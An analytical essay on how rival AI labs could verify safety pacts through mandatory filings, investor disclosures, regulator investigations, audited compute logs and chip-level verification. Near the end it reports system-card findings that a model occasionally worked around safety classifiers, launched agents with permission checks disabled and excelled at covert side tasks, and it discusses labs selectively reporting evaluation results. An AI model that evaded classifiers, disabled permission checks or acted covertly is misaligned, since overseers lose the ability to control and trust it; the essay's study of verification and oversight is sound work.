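A lab that hides its safety work from rivals may still have to describe it to a government. The European Union has required this of developers of the largest models since August 2025, and California since January 2026. Companies that sell shares to the American public must also tell investors about their business and its risks. Lab A can read many of these documents, and Lab B may be breaking the law if it lies in them, so the two labs might be able to base a pact on them.

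How useful a legal filing or mandatory report is depends on what Lab A wants it to prove. Suppose Lab B publishes the statement "we test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons". A dated copy of the page proves that Lab B made the statement. A statute may also make Lab B liable if the statement is false, but Lab A still doesn't know whether anybody ran the tests. The copy is therefore enough to show that Lab B kept a pact to publish a testing policy, but a pact to test needs proof of the testing itself.

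### Who has to file what

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Each must publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

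Labs also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reports of critical safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They submit both through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Kaplan said in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. If so, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of them, although it still covers Anthropic as a company if Anthropic has trained, or begun to train, even one larger model. Lab A can't tell from outside which of Lab B's models exceed that threshold, so it can't treat a missing report as evidence of a breach, the way the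 court treated Simons's missing licence. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this difficulty, because they told the Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act have brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Unlike California's law, it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says that office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*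 puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

Illinois's SB 315 requires labs to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). SB 315 is also the first of these state laws to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

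All three state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models normally apply if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission of the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. It can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Labs that follow the code send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with the risks. Anthropic,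 OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act's timetable let the Commission fine these developers from August 2026, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, a power that SB 53 does not give California's attorney general.

| Document | Who receives it | What the lab may hold back | Maximum penalty | What a rival gets |
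|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: frameworks and transparency reports | The public | Trade secrets and security details | $1 million per violation | The text, with gaps |
| California: incident reports and internal-deployment summaries | Office of Emergency Services | No right to redact | $1 million per violation | A yearly anonymous summary of incidents |
| New York (from 2027) | The public and state officials | Broadly as in California | $1 million per violation | The published text |
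| Illinois (from 2027) | The public and state officials | Broadly as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | The published text, and later some audit results |
| EU: frameworks, model reports and incident reports | AI Office | Sensitive details, from published summaries | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Some summaries |
| US share-offering documents | Investors and the public | Minor confidential terms in contracts | Damages up to the price of the shares | Nearly everything in them |

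### Anthropic's framework as an example

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. It also sets out tiers for judging how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Anyone can prove that Anthropic published this framework.

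Under SB 53, Anthropic is liable if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its own framework, or if it breaks the framework, even if it says nothing. Only California's attorney general can take it to court. A rival that caught Anthropic ignoring its framework could report it to the attorney general, who would decide whether to sue.

Liability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If Lab B tests a model competently, announces that the model can't help with a weapon, and turns out to be wrong, a court could still find Lab B not liable.

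The framework itself is little evidence of what a lab does in practice. Bull and Watson's test is whether the document could exist if the claim were false, and SB 53 requires every large developer it covers to publish a framework, whether or not the developer means to follow it. If Lab A starts out thinking Lab B is equally likely to run its promised tests or skip them, the framework should leave that estimate at 50%.

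The threat of a fine can make a specific claim more informative. Suppose every lab that runs its tests says so, but fear of a penalty keeps half of the labs that skip them from making the same claim. A lab that tests is then twice as likely to make the claim as one that doesn't, so Lab A should raise its estimate that a lab making the claim runs its tests from 50% to 67%. The law's power to deter lying depends on how likely a lab is to get caught and how much it would lose. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a lab that sees a competitive advantage in lying, although the attorney general could count several violations and the scandal would probably cost more than the fine.

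A lab also chooses what its framework contains. Under SB 53 it must describe its "approach" to a list of topics, such as how it sets danger thresholds and when it uses outside assessors, but the statute doesn't set the thresholds. Lab B could write a loose framework and fully comply with it. If Lab B later makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so Lab A may rely for up to a month on a rule that Lab B has already dropped.

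SB 53 was never meant to police promises between labs, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported disclosure laws because the risks were still unclear, and disclosure would help the public and scientists see them more clearly as they emerged. He now also wants the government to block the release of models that fail independent safety tests.

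### What a lab tells its investors

A false statement to investors can cost a lab much more. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in it without showing that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so its liability could in principle run to tens of billions of dollars.

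Rivals can read an S-1 only once it is public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version followed on 26 October. For almost five months, the SEC could read the draft but Anthropic's competitors could not. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, says OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027. OpenAI can therefore study Anthropic's filing before Anthropic can see OpenAI's.

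A rival would learn little about safety from much of what is in a lab's legal filings. Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company may be sued for leaving out an important risk but is rarely sued for listing too many, so Anthropic included 94 pages of risks, by Parekh's count. A careful lab and a careless one would both include the warning about extinction, so it doesn't help Lab A tell them apart.

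In securities filings, a company has to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. A skipped safety test may matter a great deal to a rival in a pact without affecting the value of the shares. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, expects these filings to be revealing because companies are "legally bound to tell the whole truth" in them, but this overstates the duty.

Statements about strategy are more useful. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators regardless of what others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If Anthropic signed a pact that ruled out using AI this way, it would probably have to tell its shareholders, and its rivals could read the announcement. A listed lab would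 therefore find it risky to promise its rivals a slowdown while promising investors the opposite. But plans change, so a statement of intent that is true when filed can be out of date within months.

### Evidence that only regulators see

The most informative documents, such as incident reports, mostly go to officials. An incident report is good evidence that something went wrong, because a report invites an investigation and a lab has little reason to report an incident that never happened. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the lab discovers the incident, and a lab that doesn't look hard for incidents will discover fewer.

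Many alarming events also fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights (its parameters) or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If Lab B's model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, Lab B would not have to report it unless the model also deceived Lab B in this way or caused damage on a catastrophic scale. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, has a broader definition that includes any theft of weights and any loss of control.

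Even when Lab B does report, Lab A will probably not find out. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-deployment summaries from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymize and combine the information. If five labs are subject to the law and the office counts one incident that was not Lab A's, Lab A knows only that it happened at one of the other four.

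Bull and Watson's theorem implies that Lab B won't volunteer a file that incriminates it, but an employee who has seen the file may be willing to. SB 53's whistleblower protections bar labs from silencing or punishing staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a competitor.

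The alternative to a confidential report is to go public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned about AI in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Rivals can read such posts, but they have only the writer's word and whatever the writer is free to publish, while an attorney general who receives a confidential report can ask for the documents behind it.

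Regulators can also demand evidence that nobody has volunteered. In September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after security incidents came to light. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC sent both labs formal demands for documents in October. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Curi's reporting. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its S-1, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding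 AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC can compare what a lab told customers in its marketing materials with what its incident files show it knew. If the two conflict, the FTC can bring a case for deceptive practices. This is one of the few processes that could prove a lab's public statement false.

Testimony also helps with the problem Bull and Watson identified, that a decider can't tell whether a lab is lying when it denies having a file. Executives who testify under oath commit a crime if they knowingly lie about something important. The FTC can question them separately, so each has to consider what the others might say. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations, whose copies of a document may survive even if the lab's copy doesn't.

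Rivals see little of this. Federal law generally bars the FTC from releasing material it obtained by compulsion in an investigation unless the supplier consents. Some would become public if the agency went to court, though a judge could seal the sensitive parts. If the FTC drops the case, Lab A won't know whether the agency found nothing, ran short of staff or decided that the problem wasn't a consumer matter. So the FTC may be able to verify facts that rivals can't observe, but it has no duty to rule on a pact between them.

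The investigations may also make labs less forthcoming. In a passage of its S-1 quoted by Lansing, Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If that is right, a lab's lawyers will advise it to disclose only what the law requires.

### Which facts filings settle

Filings are good evidence that a policy exists. If a pact requires every lab to publish a safety framework covering certain topics by a certain date, Lab A and a decider can check the same page on Lab B's website. Filings are also good evidence that a lab reported an incident, if the office that received the report will confirm it. A pact could require each lab to let the office confirm its reports.

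Spending is even easier to establish. An S-1 must include independently audited accounts, and a lab's payments also appear as income in its suppliers' accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's, revealed a contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. Lab B would need its suppliers' help to hide a bill of that size. But the accounts establish only the amount, not what the computing was for. A lab could also include a compute figure in a filing, though it would be only as reliable as the logs it came from.

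It is much harder to establish from filings whether a lab *followed* its policy. SB 53 requires large labs to follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't assign anyone to check that they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication can't fill this gap, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also points out that public information rarely reveals whether a lab softened or withheld bad results.

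Illinois's audits should help. The law includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing results, according to BillTrack50. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that a lab that fails to comply faces fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. How much an audit proves depends on how thoroughly the auditor investigates. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice reached only the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company. An audit at that level could confirm that Lab B has a testing procedure and that its paperwork is in order, but it might not detect that the paperwork omits Lab B's most capable model.

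## Can audited compute logs prove how a lab uses its chips?

An auditor who suspects that Lab B has left a model out of its paperwork can check how the lab used its chips, since a complete account of chip time would reveal any large training run. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

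In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop and what to do about it, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a lab could account for its chip use. The lab would log everything its chips do, sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable, publish the share of compute in each category and have an independent auditor check the figures. It would then move compute from capabilities work to safety research and serving customers.

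### From chip-hours to shares

Lab B would start with a database that has an entry for every piece of work its chips do. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, Lab B also records the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For customer use, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It keeps the transcript unless it has promised the customer not to retain any data.

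The links between jobs let an auditor check one entry against another. If Lab B deletes a job, other entries may still refer to it. Thousands of records are much harder to fake than a single log, because they have to be consistent with each other and with what the staff who ran the jobs remember.

Next, Lab B converts the hours on its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. A job counts as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Data preparation, experiments on algorithms and the training of stronger models all count, as does running models internally to help with any of these. Lab B also estimates how much of its compute sat idle during breakdowns, as spares or in new racks not yet in use.

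Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented lab, before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development (R&D) | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
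| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows are the lab's capabilities work, which falls from 66% of its compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, so the lab would have more to sell while it slowed down.

The hardest part is sorting capabilities work from other work, and Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define "capabilities work" crisply. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) lists what a workable definition has to achieve. Restricting the compute it covers must slow AI progress substantially, even when labs relabel their work to escape it. Reasonable experts must also mostly agree on what it covers. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that labs can still use compute for safety and give outsiders access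 to their models. They would still rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI.

Counting jobs that improve capabilities even when they also improve safety makes breaches easier to prove, but it discourages some safety research. An experiment that does both uses up part of Lab B's allowance, and a manager who is short of allowance may cut it. Exempting jobs with a safety benefit would probably be worse, because Lab B could claim such a benefit for almost anything, and the decider would again have to rule on Lab B's reasons.

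### Publishing the figures where lying is expensive

Lab B would publish its shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, say 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to appear. Suppose that 10% of the compute in that category really went on capabilities work. The chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is about

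$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

So a small sample is enough to turn up mislabelled work. Whether anybody recognises it depends on the description, which Lab B writes.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish through "a channel that punishes misreporting". They would begin with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with heavier penalties. SB 53's fines are small for a frontier lab, while a false statement to investors could cost it billions.

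Dean and Larsen don't expect penalties to stop all cheating. Executives might still lie, staff might deceive their managers, and a lab might drift towards whatever the figures don't capture without anyone lying. But they argue that a chief executive and board who could be punished for a false number will want to be sure it is true, so they will probably have staff check it. Dean and Larsen also want the lab to deny specific kinds of evasion in each report, such as passing off capabilities work as something else, so that an executive whose lab uses a loophole would have to lie about it rather than just leave it out.

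Anthropic's S-1 already gives a rough split of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the money went on R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went on serving customers. For a pact on the pace of AI development, Anthropic would also have to divide the R&D spending between capabilities and everything else.

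### The auditor's two jobs

The auditor has to check both that Lab B used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no compute the auditor can't see (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

The database helps mainly with the first. An auditor can pick an entry, read the code and ask the person who ran the job what it was for. For hidden compute the auditor has to look elsewhere, at chip purchases, electricity bills and contracts with cloud companies. Suppose Lab B truthfully reports that capabilities work takes 20% of its visible compute, but it also rents hidden chips with a tenth as much computing power and uses them only for capabilities work. Its true share is then

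$$\frac{20 + 10}{100 + 10} \approx 27\%,$$

although every entry in the database is correct.

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing agreement needs both checks, even those that never mention compute. For example, Lab B's promise to monitor all its AI agents is worth little unless the other labs know that Lab B isn't running unmonitored agents on undisclosed chips. This seems right for promises that cover everything a lab does, but it doesn't apply to a promise to publish a document or delay a model's public release, which the other labs can check without knowing anything about Lab B's chips.

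### What an error of 6% would let a decider prove

Dean and Larsen judge that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs a strong incentive to cheat. The weak points are, broadly, compute the auditor doesn't see and work the lab miscategorizes. They estimate that with stronger auditing, the error would be no more than about 6%, even with that incentive. In the copy on their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail, so the 6% is best treated as a rough estimate.

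Every share in a disclosure is a percentage of the lab's total compute, so the natural reading of the 6% is six percentage points of that total. Suppose a pact caps capabilities work at 20%, and the true share is always within six points of the audited one. A decider could then rule as follows:

| Audited share | True share | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 60–72% | Breach |
| 27% | 21–33% | Breach |
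| 24% | 18–30% | Nothing either way |
| 20% | 14–26% | Nothing either way |
| 13% | 7–19% | Compliance |

A lab whose audited share is exactly 20% therefore can't prove that it complied. The decider can establish a breach only if the audited share is above 26%, and compliance only if it is 14% or less. If the other labs must prove a breach, Lab B could use as much as 32% of its compute for capabilities work without being found in breach, because its audited share might be only 26%. If Lab B must prove compliance, it has to aim well below the cap, so an honest lab loses some of the compute that the pact was meant to allow.

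If the 6% instead meant 6% of the audited figure, an audited share of 24% would imply a true share of at least 22.6%, which is a breach. The labs would have to settle which definition applies before signing. They would also have to agree on the standard of proof, that is, how sure the auditor must be that the true share lies within the range.

The error matters less when the promised change is large. A lab still using 66% of its compute for capabilities work couldn't get its audited share below 60%, so an audit this accurate would easily show whether a lab had made the reduction in Dean and Larsen's example. The audit would not catch a lab three points over the cap.

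A cap on a share also doesn't cap the amount. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, as You found. If Lab B's compute grew at that rate, then 20% of its compute would equal the original 66% once

$$4^t = \frac{66}{20}, \qquad t \approx 0.86 \text{ years},$$

or a little over ten months. Lab B would still be doing far less capabilities work than it would without the cap, but it would be doing more than on the day it signed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent the dangers they have in mind, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

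### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic has published part of what Dean and Larsen ask for, but without the audit. The shares given earlier, 6% of research compute for safety work and 12% for AI-driven R&D, cover the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The safety share is close to the 5.9% in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab before its slowdown, where non-capabilities R&D takes 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may define safety work differently from Dean and Larsen.

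A single week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose which week to publish. Including a large training run that ended just before that week or started just after it would change the shares. Regular reports would make it harder to choose a convenient week.

No outsider had checked the figures when Anthropic released them. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measurements like these, but until they do, a rival has only Anthropic's word. One reason to believe the number anyway is that a company making up a figure to impress its rivals would probably have picked a larger one.

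Even if the 6% figure is accurate, it is little evidence of how much Anthropic cares about safety or how good its research is. The company points out that safety research usually takes much less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute doesn't measure the overall effort. This weakens any pact that requires a minimum safety share. Lab B could spend an audited 10% of its research compute on safety just by running its existing safety experiments on needlessly large models. A maximum share for capabilities work is harder to meet through waste, because wasting compute on capabilities experiments doesn't help Lab B stay under the limit.

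### What existing hardware can show

An auditor with access to Lab B's database, staff and buildings can do most of this with the chips Lab B already owns. But the auditor sees Lab B's code, data and plans, and Lab A has to trust the auditor's conclusions. Research on treaties between states usually assumes less trust, so it is a better guide to what happens when labs refuse this kind of access.

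Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools for verification were not yet feasible, but they were still hopeful because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often replace them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Some agreements would need only a few measures, but others would need a lot of new monitoring equipment in and around data centres, which could take years to develop and install.

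Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how a state uses AI chips. Three rely on people, and the other three rely on security features built into the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. Developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

This work suggests that inspectors can use existing equipment to count chips and compare electricity use with logged hours. They can also read a log and question the staff responsible for it. But if inspectors aren't allowed to see the code or the model's weights, proving to them what a particular chip computed mostly requires new equipment.

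*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, sketches a possible design for such equipment. The system captures evidence of each *forward pass* (one run of an input through a model) and ties it to a particular chip and time. An inspector could use that evidence to tell whether the chips were training a model or only running one, and whether they ran only approved models. The design also cuts the data centre off from outside networks and wipes the chips' memory, to prevent leaks and evasion.

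Trusted machines then repeat some of the work. Suppose Lab B's log records that a chip spent an hour answering customers' questions with a certain model. A trusted machine runs the same model on the same questions, and if its answers don't match the captured ones, allowing for small rounding differences, the log is false. If 6% of the log's entries were false, 49 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

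A match proves what the chip computed but not why Lab B ran the computation, because the same experiment could serve a safety team or a capabilities team. Better hardware would therefore reduce the errors from false logs and hidden chips, but it would not help settle disputes about how to classify an experiment.

None of this equipment is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres reopen. Labs in one country have an easier task than rival states. They can hire the same auditor and go to the same courts, so they could start with an ordinary audit and add the equipment later.

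### How much a proved compute figure still tells a rival

The main objection is that even if Lab B can prove exactly how much compute it used, the figure reveals less about its models every year, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Anthropic's December disclosure illustrates this, especially since many of the company's 2026 models took far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to 机器之心.

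backslashN, who saw the disclosure as bad news for monitoring compute, gave the example of a proposal known as Plan A. It would make new algorithms public and rely on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to do something dangerous with them. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become large enough.

A run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, on the assumptions used earlier for Lab B's data centre. If algorithms keep improving about sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, a lab could train an equally capable model with about 5,400 H100s a year later and about 900 two years later. Those 900 chips would draw around 1.3 megawatts, far less than the sites that Epoch's analysts can reliably find in satellite images.

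Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and the algorithms discovered in 2026 make training three times as efficient, a lab would still need $10^{26}$ operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. These figures are also guesses. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew a more modest conclusion than backslashN did: secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause can't last as long.

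Both replies seem right. Monitoring compute can work for a while, but whoever sets the threshold has to keep lowering it, which gives inspectors more sites to cover each time. This is less of a problem for a pact among a few frontier labs than for a global treaty, since the labs only have to watch each other. But even in a pact, a fixed limit on the size of a training run allows stronger models every year.

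The objection is weaker against a cap on R&D compute, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}.$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the compute that runs the experiments. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its R&D compute to supply its faster researchers, and that including this extra compute brings AI's share below half.

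Put Dean and Larsen's example into the formula. If capabilities compute falls from 66% of the total to 20% and nothing else changes, software progress falls to

$$\left(\frac{20}{66}\right)^{0.45} \approx 0.58$$

of its former rate. So a cut of 70% in compute would slow algorithms by about 42%. A limit on the size of training runs would leave the experiments alone. Lifland warns that algorithmic improvements would then pile up unused, and that AI could leap forward when the limit was lifted or somebody stole the research.

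The same formula also shows how a capped lab could recover its speed. Lab B would need about 2.7 times as much research labour to make up for the lost compute. Hiring that many good researchers would take years, but AI can supply labour too. Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. (AI labour uses compute as well, and Dean and Larsen's scheme would count it towards the cap, though a more efficient model gives more labour for the same compute.)

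Labs in a pact could therefore prove that Lab B stayed at 20% for two years and still not know how much slower Lab B had become. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is a reason to keep measuring compute, but the labs would also need to measure capability and adjust the cap. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting capability thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and shifting resources away from that research only once a lab crosses one.

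Another option is to restrict the labour as well. Under a *deployment lag*, Lab B could use only models that were at least, say, six months old for its AI research. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, it favours combining the two, because the cap slows a lab immediately and the lag has more effect over the long run. To verify a lag, the auditor would still have to account for all of Lab B's compute and check that none of its internal research used a newer model.

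## What stays private inside a lab?

An auditor would need a list of all of Lab B's models to check that it did its research only with models at least six months old. Competitors have no such list. They can test the models Lab B sells, but they can't tell how many stronger ones its staff already use. They also can't see most of what Lab B learns from its tests, how it trains its models or what it plans to do next.

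These facts stay private for different reasons. A lab keeps records of its test results and training methods, but it chooses which results to publish, and the methods are trade secrets that an outsider would struggle to interpret. Its plans may be unwritten and known to only a few people, and they can change. Some facts about a model are unknown even to the lab that built it.

### Models that only the lab uses

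The chart Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased models. The September model scored slightly above Fable 5.2 on the company's capability index. The other two were an August model that scored 175.8 and a November model that scored 186.3, according to 机器之心. The November model was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is roughly six months of progress if a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's. Kaplan confirmed that it was the strongest model Anthropic had deployed internally.

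Before the chart appeared, a rival could only guess at any of this. Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its competitors. OpenAI had also disclosed an unreleased model from November, but Anthropic had no capability score for it, so it could plot only OpenAI's released models.

A score also leaves out what the lab does with the model. Lab A would want to know how many copies Lab B runs, what they may do without a person's approval, and which safeguards Lab B has turned off. Labs disclose a little about this, for example in a *system card*, the document in which a lab describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and reported the results in the model's *System Card* (2026). In rare cases the model worked around safety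 classifiers, and in very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

A rival can't work out from the rate alone how many cases there were. In a billion responses, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100,000 cases. The figure also covers only behaviour that the monitoring caught. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception, but it reported that the model was among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

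METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an external pilot assessment of how likely the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were to start operating outside their company's control. It is encouraging that four competitors agreed to take part. But the assessment covered one month, ending in mid-March, and by November Anthropic's staff were using a much stronger model.

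### Evaluations: the lab decides what to run and report

Anthropic publishes system cards and periodic risk reports that together run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, responds to that line by pointing out that such an account can be incomplete without anyone lying.

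A lab first chooses which tests to run. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, though it also hired outside testers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that someone built. A different set might have given a different answer. Lab A also can't easily compare results from different labs. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that labs often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

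A lab can mislead its rivals more by choosing which results to report than by choosing which tests to run. Suppose Lab B's new model is no safer than its last one, so each independent test is equally likely to favour either model. If Lab B names ten tests in advance, the new model has about a 0.1% chance of winning all ten. If Lab B runs 20 tests and publishes only the best ten, it has a 59% chance of having ten wins to report. Lab A would see the same ten wins in either case. All ten results can be true, and an auditor who repeated those tests would find nothing wrong.

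Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat two earlier ones on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". Even from wording this precise, a rival can't tell whether Anthropic ran other cyber evaluations that it left out.

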